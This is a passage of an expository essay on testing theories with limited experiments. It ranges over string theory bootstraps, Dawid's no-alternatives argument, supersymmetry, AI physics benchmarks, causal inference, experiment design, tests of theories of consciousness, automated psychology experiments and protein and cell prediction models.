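where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Gabriele Veneziano wrote down this formula in 1968 to describe hadrons, and string theory grew out of it. Similar reasoning gives the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude for closed strings, the kind that includes the graviton.

The result depends mostly on the last two assumptions, ultrasoftness and minimal zeros. Ordinary quantum field theories can satisfy the first four, but ultrasoftness excludes them because their amplitudes cannot fall as quickly as it requires. Cheung and colleagues call minimal zeros their "least conservative condition". They give three families of amplitudes that have extra zeros and involve no contradiction. Requiring the fewest zeros is a way of choosing the simplest formula, so it affects only the prior odds.

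Later derivations use different assumptions but have the same weakness. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) proves the formula is unique given "some additional stringy input", which is either of two sets of conditions that string amplitudes satisfy. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) combines another form of ultrasoftness with the assumption that one low-energy coefficient is as small as possible. *Bootstrapping Fermionic Veneziano Amplitudes from Regge Zeros* (2026) extends Cheung and colleagues' method to fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons.

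If gravity is ultrasoft, these results leave few alternatives to strings at this level of approximation. They are therefore useful to someone who already has a reason to accept that premise, but they give someone who doubts it much less reason to believe in strings. They also don't identify which of the 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions describes our universe.

### Dawid's argument from the lack of alternatives

The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended physicists' trust in string theory on other grounds. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) summarizes his three arguments. First, physicists have found no other consistent theory of all the forces. Second, string theory explains things nobody designed it to explain, such as the entropy of black holes, which measures how many internal states they have. Third, earlier theories that physicists adopted for lack of alternatives, such as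 the Standard Model, later passed experimental tests.

The first argument matters most. In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave it a Bayesian form. Let T be the claim that the theory is right, F the failure to find a rival, and k the number of rivals that meet the same requirements. Then

P(T | F) = Σₖ P(T | k) P(k | F)

If k is large, T is less likely to be right and a search is less likely to fail. The failure therefore makes small values of k more probable, which raises the probability of T.

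Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is the only one that meets the requirements, and a 90% chance that nine rivals also meet them. Suppose also that one of the theories that meet the requirements is right, and that each is equally likely to be. The theory then starts with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. If nine rivals existed and a search had a 20% chance of finding each one, it would miss them all 13% of the time. Finding none would therefore raise the chance that there are no rivals from 10% to 45%, and the theory's probability from 19% to 51%.

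But if the search had only a 1% chance of finding each rival, it would miss all nine 91% of the time. Finding none would then raise the theory's probability from 19% to only 19.8%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for quantum gravity. Kyle Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives suggests a low figure, and most of the effort has gone into developing string theory rather than looking for rivals to it.

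The number of rivals is also unknown before the search. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports Menon's objection that the argument gives significant support only with very carefully chosen prior probabilities. In the example, if the chance that no rivals exist is 0.1% instead of 10%, even the better search raises the theory's probability only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Dawid answers that a successful research field makes the necessary priors plausible.

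That answer relies on his argument from past successes. As *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) explains, the idea is that if similar theories have done well, there were probably few alternatives to them, and one can assume the same about the new theory. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* objects that Einstein was checking his theory against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and that rivals were available. String theorists have no such observation to check their theory against, which weakens the comparison.

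The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected to this kind of reasoning in *Nature* in 2014. They argued that physicists should be able to name an observation that would make them give up a theory, and that a theory isn't scientific if no such observation exists. They also feared that lowering this standard would damage public trust in science.

Dawid defended non-empirical confirmation in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). He uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense, in which anything that raises a theory's probability confirms it, and does not propose to replace experiments. His arguments rest on observations of how research has gone rather than of what the theory predicts. Dawid is right that a failed search for alternative theories can be evidence. But Ellis and Silk's worry remains reasonable, because a physicist can find the failure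 very convincing without being able to measure how thorough the search was.

### Supersymmetry as a test of physicists' judgment

Supersymmetry shows how this sort of judgment can go wrong. In a supersymmetric theory, every known particle has a partner whose spin differs by one half. Many theorists expected the LHC to find these superpartners, mainly because of naturalness, the idea that a theory should not depend on enormous numbers cancelling almost exactly.

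The Higgs boson appears to need such a cancellation. Virtual particles, chiefly top quarks, change the square of its mass by roughly

0.04 × Λ²

where Λ is the energy at which the Standard Model stops being accurate. If Λ is the Planck energy, this correction is about 4 × 10³² times the measured value of (125 GeV)². The Higgs boson's original mass would then have to cancel it to about one part in 10³². No law forbids this, but it looks like a remarkable coincidence.

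In a supersymmetric theory, the superpartners cancel most of the correction. The remainder depends on the square of their masses. It can be about 60 times larger than the formula gives with a superpartner's mass in place of Λ, because the effect builds up from very high energies. With superpartners of about 300 GeV, the remaining cancellation would be only one part in 14. Supersymmetry was also attractive because the lightest superpartner could be dark matter and the strengths of three forces would become equal at about 10¹⁶ GeV.

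The LHC has found no superpartners, and in 2016 a group of theorists who had bet on a discovery conceded. In the simplest scenarios, the LHC experiments have excluded partners of the gluon with masses up to roughly 2,300 GeV and partners of the top quark up to roughly 1,200 GeV. By the estimate above, a top partner of 1,200 GeV requires a cancellation of about one part in 200.

Defenders of supersymmetry reply that one part in 200 is still far better than one part in 10³². Some superpartners could be light but hard to detect, for example if they decay into particles with very little energy. Other defenders drop naturalness and let most superpartners be very heavy, while keeping the dark matter and the equal force strengths. String theory generally uses supersymmetry but does not require superpartners light enough for the LHC to produce.

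How much the LHC's failure to find superpartners counts against supersymmetry depends on what the theory predicted. Suppose the version based on naturalness gave the LHC a 90% chance of finding them, and the chance was 5% if that version was false. Finding none then divides the odds on that version by about 9.5. But a version in which the masses were equally likely to fall in any of the 17 powers of ten from 100 GeV to the Planck energy loses only about one seventeenth of its probability, because it gave the LHC little chance of finding any superpartners.

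The argument for the Higgs boson was stronger than the one for light superpartners, because the theory gave impossible probabilities without a Higgs or a substitute, but only looked implausible without light superpartners. Dawid could fairly add that his no-alternatives argument would not have supported supersymmetry at the LHC, since theorists had several other explanations for the Higgs mass, such as extra dimensions. But the failure to find superpartners there suggests that physicists should give their sense of what is plausible less weight than many did, and that applies to minimal zeros as well.

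### What AI can do in theoretical physics

AI has become very good at the calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from experts in many fields. One problem was to adapt a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four and then solve difficult equations numerically. The work took a coauthor of the original paper about a day.

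GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46. Without web access, both answered 46, so they had probably memorized a lot of the literature. Chandra and colleagues first thought Astra had made several more mistakes, but the errors were in the experts' solutions. Every model missed the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This problem was closer than the others to inferring a theory from data, but its intended answer also relied on a loose reading of the question.

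Some older tests had made the models look much weaker. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere check answers that had been marked wrong. In three sets of problems from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent errors came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, though the second figure covers only 54 of the original 70 questions. Most of the rise came from better grading, since the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions before anyone repaired them.

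Scores are much lower when nobody knows the answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of them on average, according to four AI judges. That is still a high rate for open problems, but the judges had no correct solutions to compare with.

Physicists now use these systems heavily. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Andreas Karch runs agents around the clock and checks one of his old papers a day with Astra, which finds something to raise in nearly all of them. Juan Maldacena, a leading string theorist, uses AI for literature searches and calculations that used to be too long to do. Kagan-Kans adds that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it isn't clear how quickly AI can help with them.

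Chandra and colleagues think choosing problems is now the main obstacle. Their test covers only the work that remains after a physicist has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents that propose new problems concentrate on uninteresting details. When a problem proves too hard, agents also rarely find an easier one that is still worth solving, as a good researcher would. As of October 2026, they knew of no major breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent.

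Dawid's argument would be stronger if AI systems could explore a wide range of possible theories and still found no rival to string theory, because their failure would be better evidence than the failure of a few thousand physicists with similar training. They might also find rivals, which would weaken the case for string theory.

### An AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity

In November 2026 Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, published a new candidate theory of quantum gravity. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the theory's calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over months, using about 400 million tokens.

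Chandrasekaran describes a region of spacetime using data on the paths of light rays along its boundary. On this boundary, some of Einstein's equations become simple enough to solve exactly, and he applies quantum rules to what remains. He limits the size of the region with a "clock" based on how far a light ray travels from near the region's earliest point to its widest part. He then argues that a region of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, and derives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole.

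In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), Oppenheim doubts that the proposal amounts to a theory of quantum gravity. He suggests three checks for any candidate: it should give the right black hole entropy by counting states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. He concludes that the proposal passes none of them. For example, it assumes the symmetry instead of proving it. Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this approach. They judged that the proposal overcomes one, avoids seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He did not check all their work, and he has a rival theory, but his main objections don't depend on the agents' work or his theory.

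Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examined the claim about a finite number of states four days after the paper appeared. Gravitational waves delay the light rays, which raises the clock's reading, and even empty space has quantum fluctuations of this kind. Mogni proved that, in a simplified version of the theory, including ever shorter fluctuations pushes the lowest possible reading above any limit, so no states would fit inside a region of limited size. Subtracting the fluctuations of empty space avoids this, but for a simplified clock that stays well behaved, infinitely many states then fit.

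Oppenheim and Mogni also find a gap in the proof that the number of states is finite, because a key step works only if the number is already finite. These objections do not refute the full theory, since its more complicated equations might cancel the troublesome fluctuations, though Mogni conjectures that they don't. One state with a finite delay in the full theory would disprove the conjecture. Finding such a state, or proving that none exists, requires only mathematics.

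## Cause and effect: when only an intervention can decide

Theories of quantum gravity are hard to test because nobody can build most of the relevant experiments. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics often have plenty of data, but much of it comes from observing people rather than from experiments. Mathematicians have proved that such data can't settle some questions of cause and effect.

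Suppose a survey finds that stress (X), poor sleep (Y) and low mood (Z) tend to occur together. Stress might cause poor sleep, which then lowers mood (X→Y→Z). Low mood might cause poor sleep, which then causes stress (X←Y←Z). Or poor sleep might cause both of the others (X←Y→Z). Researchers call these diagrams causal graphs, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. In a fourth graph, X→Y←Z, stress and low mood both disturb sleep but are unrelated to each other. Statisticians call Y a collider in this graph because both arrows point to it.

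### Different graphs, same data

Let each variable be 1 if a person has the problem and 0 if not. For X→Y→Z, suppose half of people are stressed, Y matches X in 80% of cases, and Z matches Y in 80% of cases. The probability that someone has all three problems is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Starting from Z and working backwards, or from Y and working outwards, gives the same product.

For the collider, suppose that stress and low mood each affect half of people, independently of each other, and that poor sleep affects 10% of people with neither problem, 50% of those with one and 90% of those with both.

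| Values of X, Y, Z | X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z or X←Y→Z | X→Y←Z |
|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 001 or 110 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 011 or 100 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 010 or 101 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The collider differs from the first three graphs in its conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In the first three graphs, 80% of poor sleepers are stressed, whether or not their mood is low. In the collider, stress and mood are unrelated in the whole population but related among poor sleepers. Of the poor sleepers with low mood, 64% are stressed, compared with 83% of those without it, because low mood can't explain the second group's poor sleep.

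In 1990 Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs without feedback loops imply the same conditional independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with two direct causes that have no direct link to each other. Graphs that agree in both respects form a Markov equivalence class. The 25 possible graphs for three variables fall into 11 classes. If every pair among ten variables has a direct link, there are no unshielded colliders, so all 3,628,800 such graphs belong to one class.

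More data would not help to choose within a class. By Bayes' rule,

P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y) = P(z) P(y|z) P(x|y) = P(y) P(x|y) P(z|y)

so whatever probabilities one of these graphs produces, the others can produce too. A larger survey would measure the numbers in the table more precisely, but they would still fit all three graphs. More computing would not help either, since the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible survey.

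The graphs do differ in what they predict about interventions. Suppose researchers wake randomly chosen people during the night. If X→Y→Z is right, this lowers their mood but does not make them more stressed. If X←Y←Z is right, it causes stress but does not affect mood, and if X←Y→Z is right, it does both. One experiment would therefore show which graph is right. Where no such experiment is possible or ethical, researchers cannot choose between the graphs without adding assumptions.

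### What stronger assumptions add

In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published LiNGAM, a method that can recover the direction of cause and effect from observations alone. It assumes that effects are linear, that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the random influences on each variable are independent and not normally distributed.

Suppose Y = X + E, where X and the noise E are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. To test whether Y causes X instead, one fits the best straight line for X given Y, which is X = Y/2 plus an error. The error is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or +1 when Y is 0. The error therefore depends on Y, which the assumptions forbid, so X must be the cause. If X and E were normally distributed, the error would be independent of Y, and both directions would satisfy the assumptions.

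Researchers can check some of these assumptions by testing whether the noise follows a normal distribution and whether it is independent of the supposed cause. If neither direction passes, at least one assumption is false. But a pass does not prove that the assumptions hold. In the example, Y could cause X by a mechanism whose noise disappears whenever Y is 2 or −2, which would produce exactly the same data. One can construct a reverse mechanism that matches the data for any two variables. Without an experiment, the only reason to doubt such a mechanism is its low prior probability.

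Background knowledge can also indicate which of two variables causes the other. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right for 97% of the pairs in a standard test set, while the best methods that analyzed measurements were right for about 84%. The model may have memorized some answers, since the test set was public. Even where it hadn't, it was drawing on what people had written about the variables, much of which rests on earlier experiments and on physics. This can save researchers from repeating work, but it gives no such help with a pair that nobody has studied.

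Language models can also produce convincing causal explanations that cannot be tested with the available data. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students from various fields which features of academic papers correlate with discussing racial or gender inequality, and why. The models predicted these correlations about as well as the average human participant, or better. Independent raters who did not know the source also rated the models' theories higher in quality. The models' theories were more complex, but the extra complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions. Because the data were observational, even an accurate prediction could not show that the causal explanation behind it was right.

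### How many experiments it takes

Bell found a way to test a dispute that had seemed untestable. Reasoning can also show how few experiments will settle a question. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments researchers need to find every causal link among N variables.

Here, an experiment randomizes some variables and observes the rest. Randomizing a variable removes the causal arrows into it, because chance now sets its value. If researchers randomize X but not Y, and Y still varies with X whatever else they hold fixed, then X directly causes Y. If it doesn't, either Y causes X or the two have no direct link. To find out which, researchers can randomize Y instead, or randomize neither and see whether a link appears. They can't learn anything about the link between X and Y from an experiment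 that randomizes both.

Randomizing one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Randomizing many at once takes only

log₂(N) + 1

rounded down if N is not a power of two. For 1,000 variables, that reduces the number from 999 to 10.

Suppose eight variables are numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second uses the second digit, and the third uses the last. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one of them but not the other. Variable 111 is randomized in all three experiments, so a fourth study observes all eight variables without intervening.

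It is often impractical to randomize half the variables at once. If researchers can randomize at most k, where k is less than half of N, they need

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k)

experiments in the worst case. With 64 variables and k = 8, that makes 19, compared with 63 one at a time and 7 with no limit.

These results assume that the variables have no hidden common causes or feedback loops. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, which would take an unlimited number of participants. They therefore give the number of experiments needed, but not the people or money needed for each one. A cleverer strategy could not reduce the worst-case number of experiments any further.

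### Choosing the most informative experiment

When researchers can afford only one experiment, they can compare the options by expected information gain. This is the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce their uncertainty about which theory is true. If H is the uncertainty in bits, T the theory and D the result,

expected information gain = H(T) − average of H(T | D)

This equals the mutual information between T and D. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when the odds are even.

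Suppose theories A and B are equally probable, and each of two experiments can come out "yes" or "no".

| | Chance of "yes" under A | Chance of "yes" under B | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.07 bits |
| Experiment 2 | 0% | 25% | 0.14 bits |

The theories' predictions are further apart in experiment 1, but experiment 2 is expected to provide almost twice as much information. In experiment 1, a "yes" raises the probability of B to 62% and a "no" raises the probability of A to 71%. In experiment 2, a "no" raises the probability of A only to 57%, but a "yes", which has a 12.5% chance, rules A out.

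For the graphs X→Y→Z and X←Y←Z with the probabilities in the earlier table, any survey has an expected information gain of zero. A researcher who calculated this first would not pay for a bigger survey.

### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists have tried to apply this principle to consciousness by having rivals agree on a test in advance. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of two leading theories and researchers who favored neither. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about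 it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this process.

Both sides registered their predictions and the criteria for passing or failing before the test. Neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity. The researchers used brain scanners for most participants and electrodes inside the skull for 34 patients with epilepsy.

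| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the image? | Mostly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both areas, but orientation clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
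| Which areas synchronize? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one fit the workspace theory better |

The missing second burst is the most serious problem for the workspace theory. The same prefrontal areas responded strongly when the images appeared, so the method was probably sensitive enough to detect a second burst. The main problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchronization, though only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it should have occurred.

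Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. Both theories combine a mathematical or computational core with a claim about where in the brain that core operates, and the experiment tested only the claims about location. A supporter could therefore change the location and keep the core, as Duhem would have expected. The theories also did not assign probabilities to the results, so nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine such evidence.

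Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that several other theories share the predictions tested. For example, some theories that explain consciousness by the brain's representations of its own states also predict detailed visual content in the prefrontal cortex. A failed prediction then counts against every theory that shares it and doesn't help choose between them. The paper argues that only measurements on which theories make opposite predictions can decide between them.

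The experiment also controlled what people saw but only recorded what their brains did. Finding information about an image in the prefrontal cortex does not show that consciousness of the image depends on that area. To show this, researchers would have to change the activity there and see whether the experience changed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in non-human primates and mice. In animals, researchers can also record single neurons, which they can rarely do in people.

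### Automated psychology experiments

Some theories in psychology are precise enough to write as computer programs, which makes them easier to compare. In 2026 two groups built AI systems that propose such theories, design experiments, recruit people online and revise the theories based on the results.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that keeps two competing theories at a time. For each theory, an AI agent designs an experiment in which that theory should do better than its rival, and simulations check whether 25 participants would be enough to tell the two apart. In the experiments, participants chose between two products using ratings from experts whose accuracy they knew. After people have taken part, the system replaces or revises the weaker theory.

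In the first run, experts rated each product 0 or 1. After ten experiments with 250 people in total, one of the two final theories was clearly more accurate than the other, with a mean squared error of 0.010 against 0.048. According to that theory, people weight experts by their accuracy but exaggerate or flatten the differences between them.

In the second run, the experts used a wider scale, and the two final theories tied with an error of 0.018 each. In one theory, each extra point on the scale matters less than the one before, while in the other, people only check whether a rating reaches some threshold. Jagadish and colleagues chose the theory of diminishing returns because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the product pairs, compared with 20% for the diminishing-returns theory.

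They then tested the chosen theory on new participants, with predictions registered in advance. It predicted choices better than three older theories did, but the comparison did not include the threshold theory. When one product was better by a point low on the scale (1 against 0) and the other by a point high on it (5 against 4), people chose the first 58% of the time. Diminishing returns predicts this preference, but the threshold theory could also explain it if more people have a threshold of 1 than of 5. Testing each person on every step of the scale would help tell the two theories apart, because a person with a single threshold should respond to only one step. The tie is therefore probably transient underdetermination.

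In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, Auto-Psych, which chooses its questions by expected information gain. They applied it to three classic tasks. In one, people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. In another, they work out which object a speaker means by a word such as "glasses". In the third, they see a few numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, and decide whether another number belongs with them. For the number task, the system drew on an existing set of 272,700 responses instead of running new experiments.

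In all three tasks, Auto-Psych found theories that fit people's answers better than leading published ones, but separate runs did not agree on one theory. In the number task, a theory in which people treat examples as weak evidence for a rule did best on new data. A theory about limited memory came close, and did better on the data the system had already seen. For the word task, Prystawski and colleagues ran a registered follow-up with 1,108 people. The theories from two of the three runs significantly outperformed the best starting theory, but the theory from the third run did not.

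The new theories are also more complicated. The best one for coin flips has 17 adjustable numbers for the whole group and 6 more for each person, while no starting theory had more than 7 in total. Removing some of these numbers made little difference, but the simplified theory still needed more than any starting theory. As Li and colleagues note, nobody has compared either system with human researchers running the same project, so we can't tell how much the automation adds beyond speed.

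### When theories mislead the choice of experiments

Expected information gain depends on the list of theories used to calculate it. If the true theory is missing from the list, the calculation may favor experiments that distinguish well between two wrong theories but reveal little about where both fail.

A simulation by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman suggests that this could be a serious problem. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes how the three researchers programmed simulated scientists to collect data, build theories and share their results. The simulated scientists that chose experiments at random built the most accurate theories. Those that tried to confirm a theory, refute it or settle a disagreement collected a narrower range of data. They rated themselves as successful because their theories fit that data well, but the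 theories were often wrong about everything outside that range.

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, ran a similar test in which a simulated researcher tried to recover four established models of human thinking. Choosing experimental conditions at random did at least as well as the alternatives in most cases. But looking for conditions where the current theory would fail worked better for a model of how people choose between gambles. The simulated researcher could use only a simple statistical formula that could not match the true models exactly, so the true theory was never among the theories it could consider.

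Dubova cautions that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. Choosing experiments at random is also wasteful when the list of theories is good, because most experiments might not distinguish between the theories. In their follow-up on the word task, Prystawski and colleagues chose half of the questions by expected information gain and half at random. This seems a sensible compromise, since the random half can reveal errors that all the listed theories share.

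### Acting when the data give only a range

Governments and doctors often have to act before anyone can run the right experiment. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects to the common practice of picking one theory that fits the data and making exact predictions from it. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he criticizes Milton Friedman for advising economists to choose one theory even if the choice is partly arbitrary. Manski recommends partial identification, working out the full range of answers that the data and well-supported assumptions allow.

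Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 60 of 100 patients, and 42 of the 60 recovered. Of the 40 untreated patients, 20 recovered. Nobody knows why some patients received the treatment and others did not. If all 100 had received it, the same 42 would have recovered, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 40, for a total of 42 to 82. If nobody had received it, between 20 and 80 would have recovered. Treating everyone instead of nobody could therefore have led to as many as 62 more recoveries or 38 fewer. A million patients with the same percentages would give the same range as a percentage of patients.

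One could narrow the range by assuming that doctors chose whom to treat at random. The treatment would then look helpful, because 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the others. But if doctors mostly treated the healthiest patients, the treatment might do nothing or even cause harm. Stating the range shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption of random treatment.

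The range can still guide a decision. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best policy. Treating everyone could lose up to 38 recoveries per 100 patients, and treating nobody could lose up to 62. Treating 62% of patients reduces the worst-case loss to about 24. If doctors choose those patients by lottery, the policy is also a randomized experiment, and its results will show whether the treatment works.

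## Biology: predicting proteins, cells and experimental results

Cell biologists have tested only a tiny share of the possible treatments, mostly in a few types of cell. Many people hope that computers can predict the results of the experiments that haven't been run, partly because computers did so well at predicting the shapes of proteins. Existing data on proteins contained enough information to predict their shapes once inference methods improved, but existing data on cells may contain too little to predict how they would respond to untested treatments.

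### Working out a protein's shape from its relatives

A protein is a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and sometimes fails. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported in 2021 that only 35% of human proteins matched an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. Many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

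In principle, a protein's amino acid sequence and the laws of physics should be enough to work out its shape. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, this approach had limited success because simulating even a moderate-sized protein took too much computation and the physical models were not accurate enough.

Related proteins provide another source of information. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. Among related proteins from many species, researchers will therefore find mostly plus-minus and minus-plus pairs. If these are equally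 common and no other pairs occur, knowing the charge at one position provides one bit of information about the charge at the other.

But position 85 may also touch position 140. Positions 20 and 140 will then be correlated without touching, just as stress and low mood can be correlated only because both are linked to poor sleep. Around 2010, researchers began fitting a single statistical model to all the positions at once, which separates direct contacts from indirect correlations. This improved predictions from sequences already collected, while cheap DNA sequencing was adding many more.

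AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built in 2020, is a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. It can also use the solved structures of similar proteins. It repeatedly updates an estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related and checks the pairs against one another, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. It then places the atoms in space. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures, which laboratories had solved over five decades, and on the network's own most confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

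The test was CASP, a contest held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organizers hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have just solved but not released, or are about to solve. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 0.88 on average across 96 targets in 2020. The score is the share of amino acids placed within a cutoff distance of their positions in the laboratory structure, averaged over four cutoffs from 1 to 8 ångströms. The predicted backbone was typically off by about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

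The DeepMind team also found that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than about 100 added little. The network still needed records of related proteins and had not replaced them with a theory of folding, but most proteins had enough of these records.

Predicting the shape of a single protein is now routine. DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins in 2022, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA or drugs. In the 2024 round of CASP, a blind test of structure prediction, RNA and antibodies bound to their targets were still much harder to predict. Laboratories have solved relatively few RNA structures, and an antibody and a new virus have not evolved together long enough to leave the correlated mutations that help show where two proteins touch.

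DeepMind has since applied a similar approach to the DNA that controls when genes are active. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained a model on DNA sequences and existing surveys of human and mouse cells. Most surveys include too few people to show directly which DNA variants change a gene's activity, but a model can learn instead from differences among the genome's many thousands of control regions. Here too, better inference got more out of existing data. When 90% of its selections had to be right, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many causal variants as earlier models.

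### Large models against simple formulas

To learn what a gene does, biologists can reduce its activity with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks the gene without cutting it. They then count the RNA molecules in individual cells to see which other genes became more or less active. A "virtual cell" would predict those counts without the experiment. Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks meant for many tasks, on RNA counts from millions of cells, most of which had not been experimentally altered.

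Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately crude formulas. In one dataset, researchers had made 100 genes more active one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of leukemia cells called K562. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The rival formula, applied to logarithms of the counts, was

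result for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for undisturbed cells

The formula uses no data on pairs, yet its error across the 1,000 most active genes was substantially smaller than every model's.

The formula can't predict unexpected combined effects of two genes, so a good model should have an advantage there. The dataset contained 5,035 of these effects among 124,000 possibilities, but the models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change from undisturbed cells.

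In other datasets, the models had to predict the effect of turning down a gene that was never turned down in the training data. None consistently beat the average effect of turning down the genes that were. *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets. Averages do well because cells react to many kinds of disruption in similar ways, for example by growing more slowly.

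Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested only four datasets and mostly used the models' default settings, so better tuning might have helped. But the main dispute is about how to measure success. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that several later studies found measures on which foundation models do better, and treats the question as open.

How well a prediction method appears to perform depends heavily on the measure used. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. For most datasets, predicted and actual gene activity had a correlation above 0.95, but predicting no change also scores well on this measure because most genes hardly change when one gene is turned down. The methods did much worse at predicting the changes themselves, and none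 worked consistently on new cell types.

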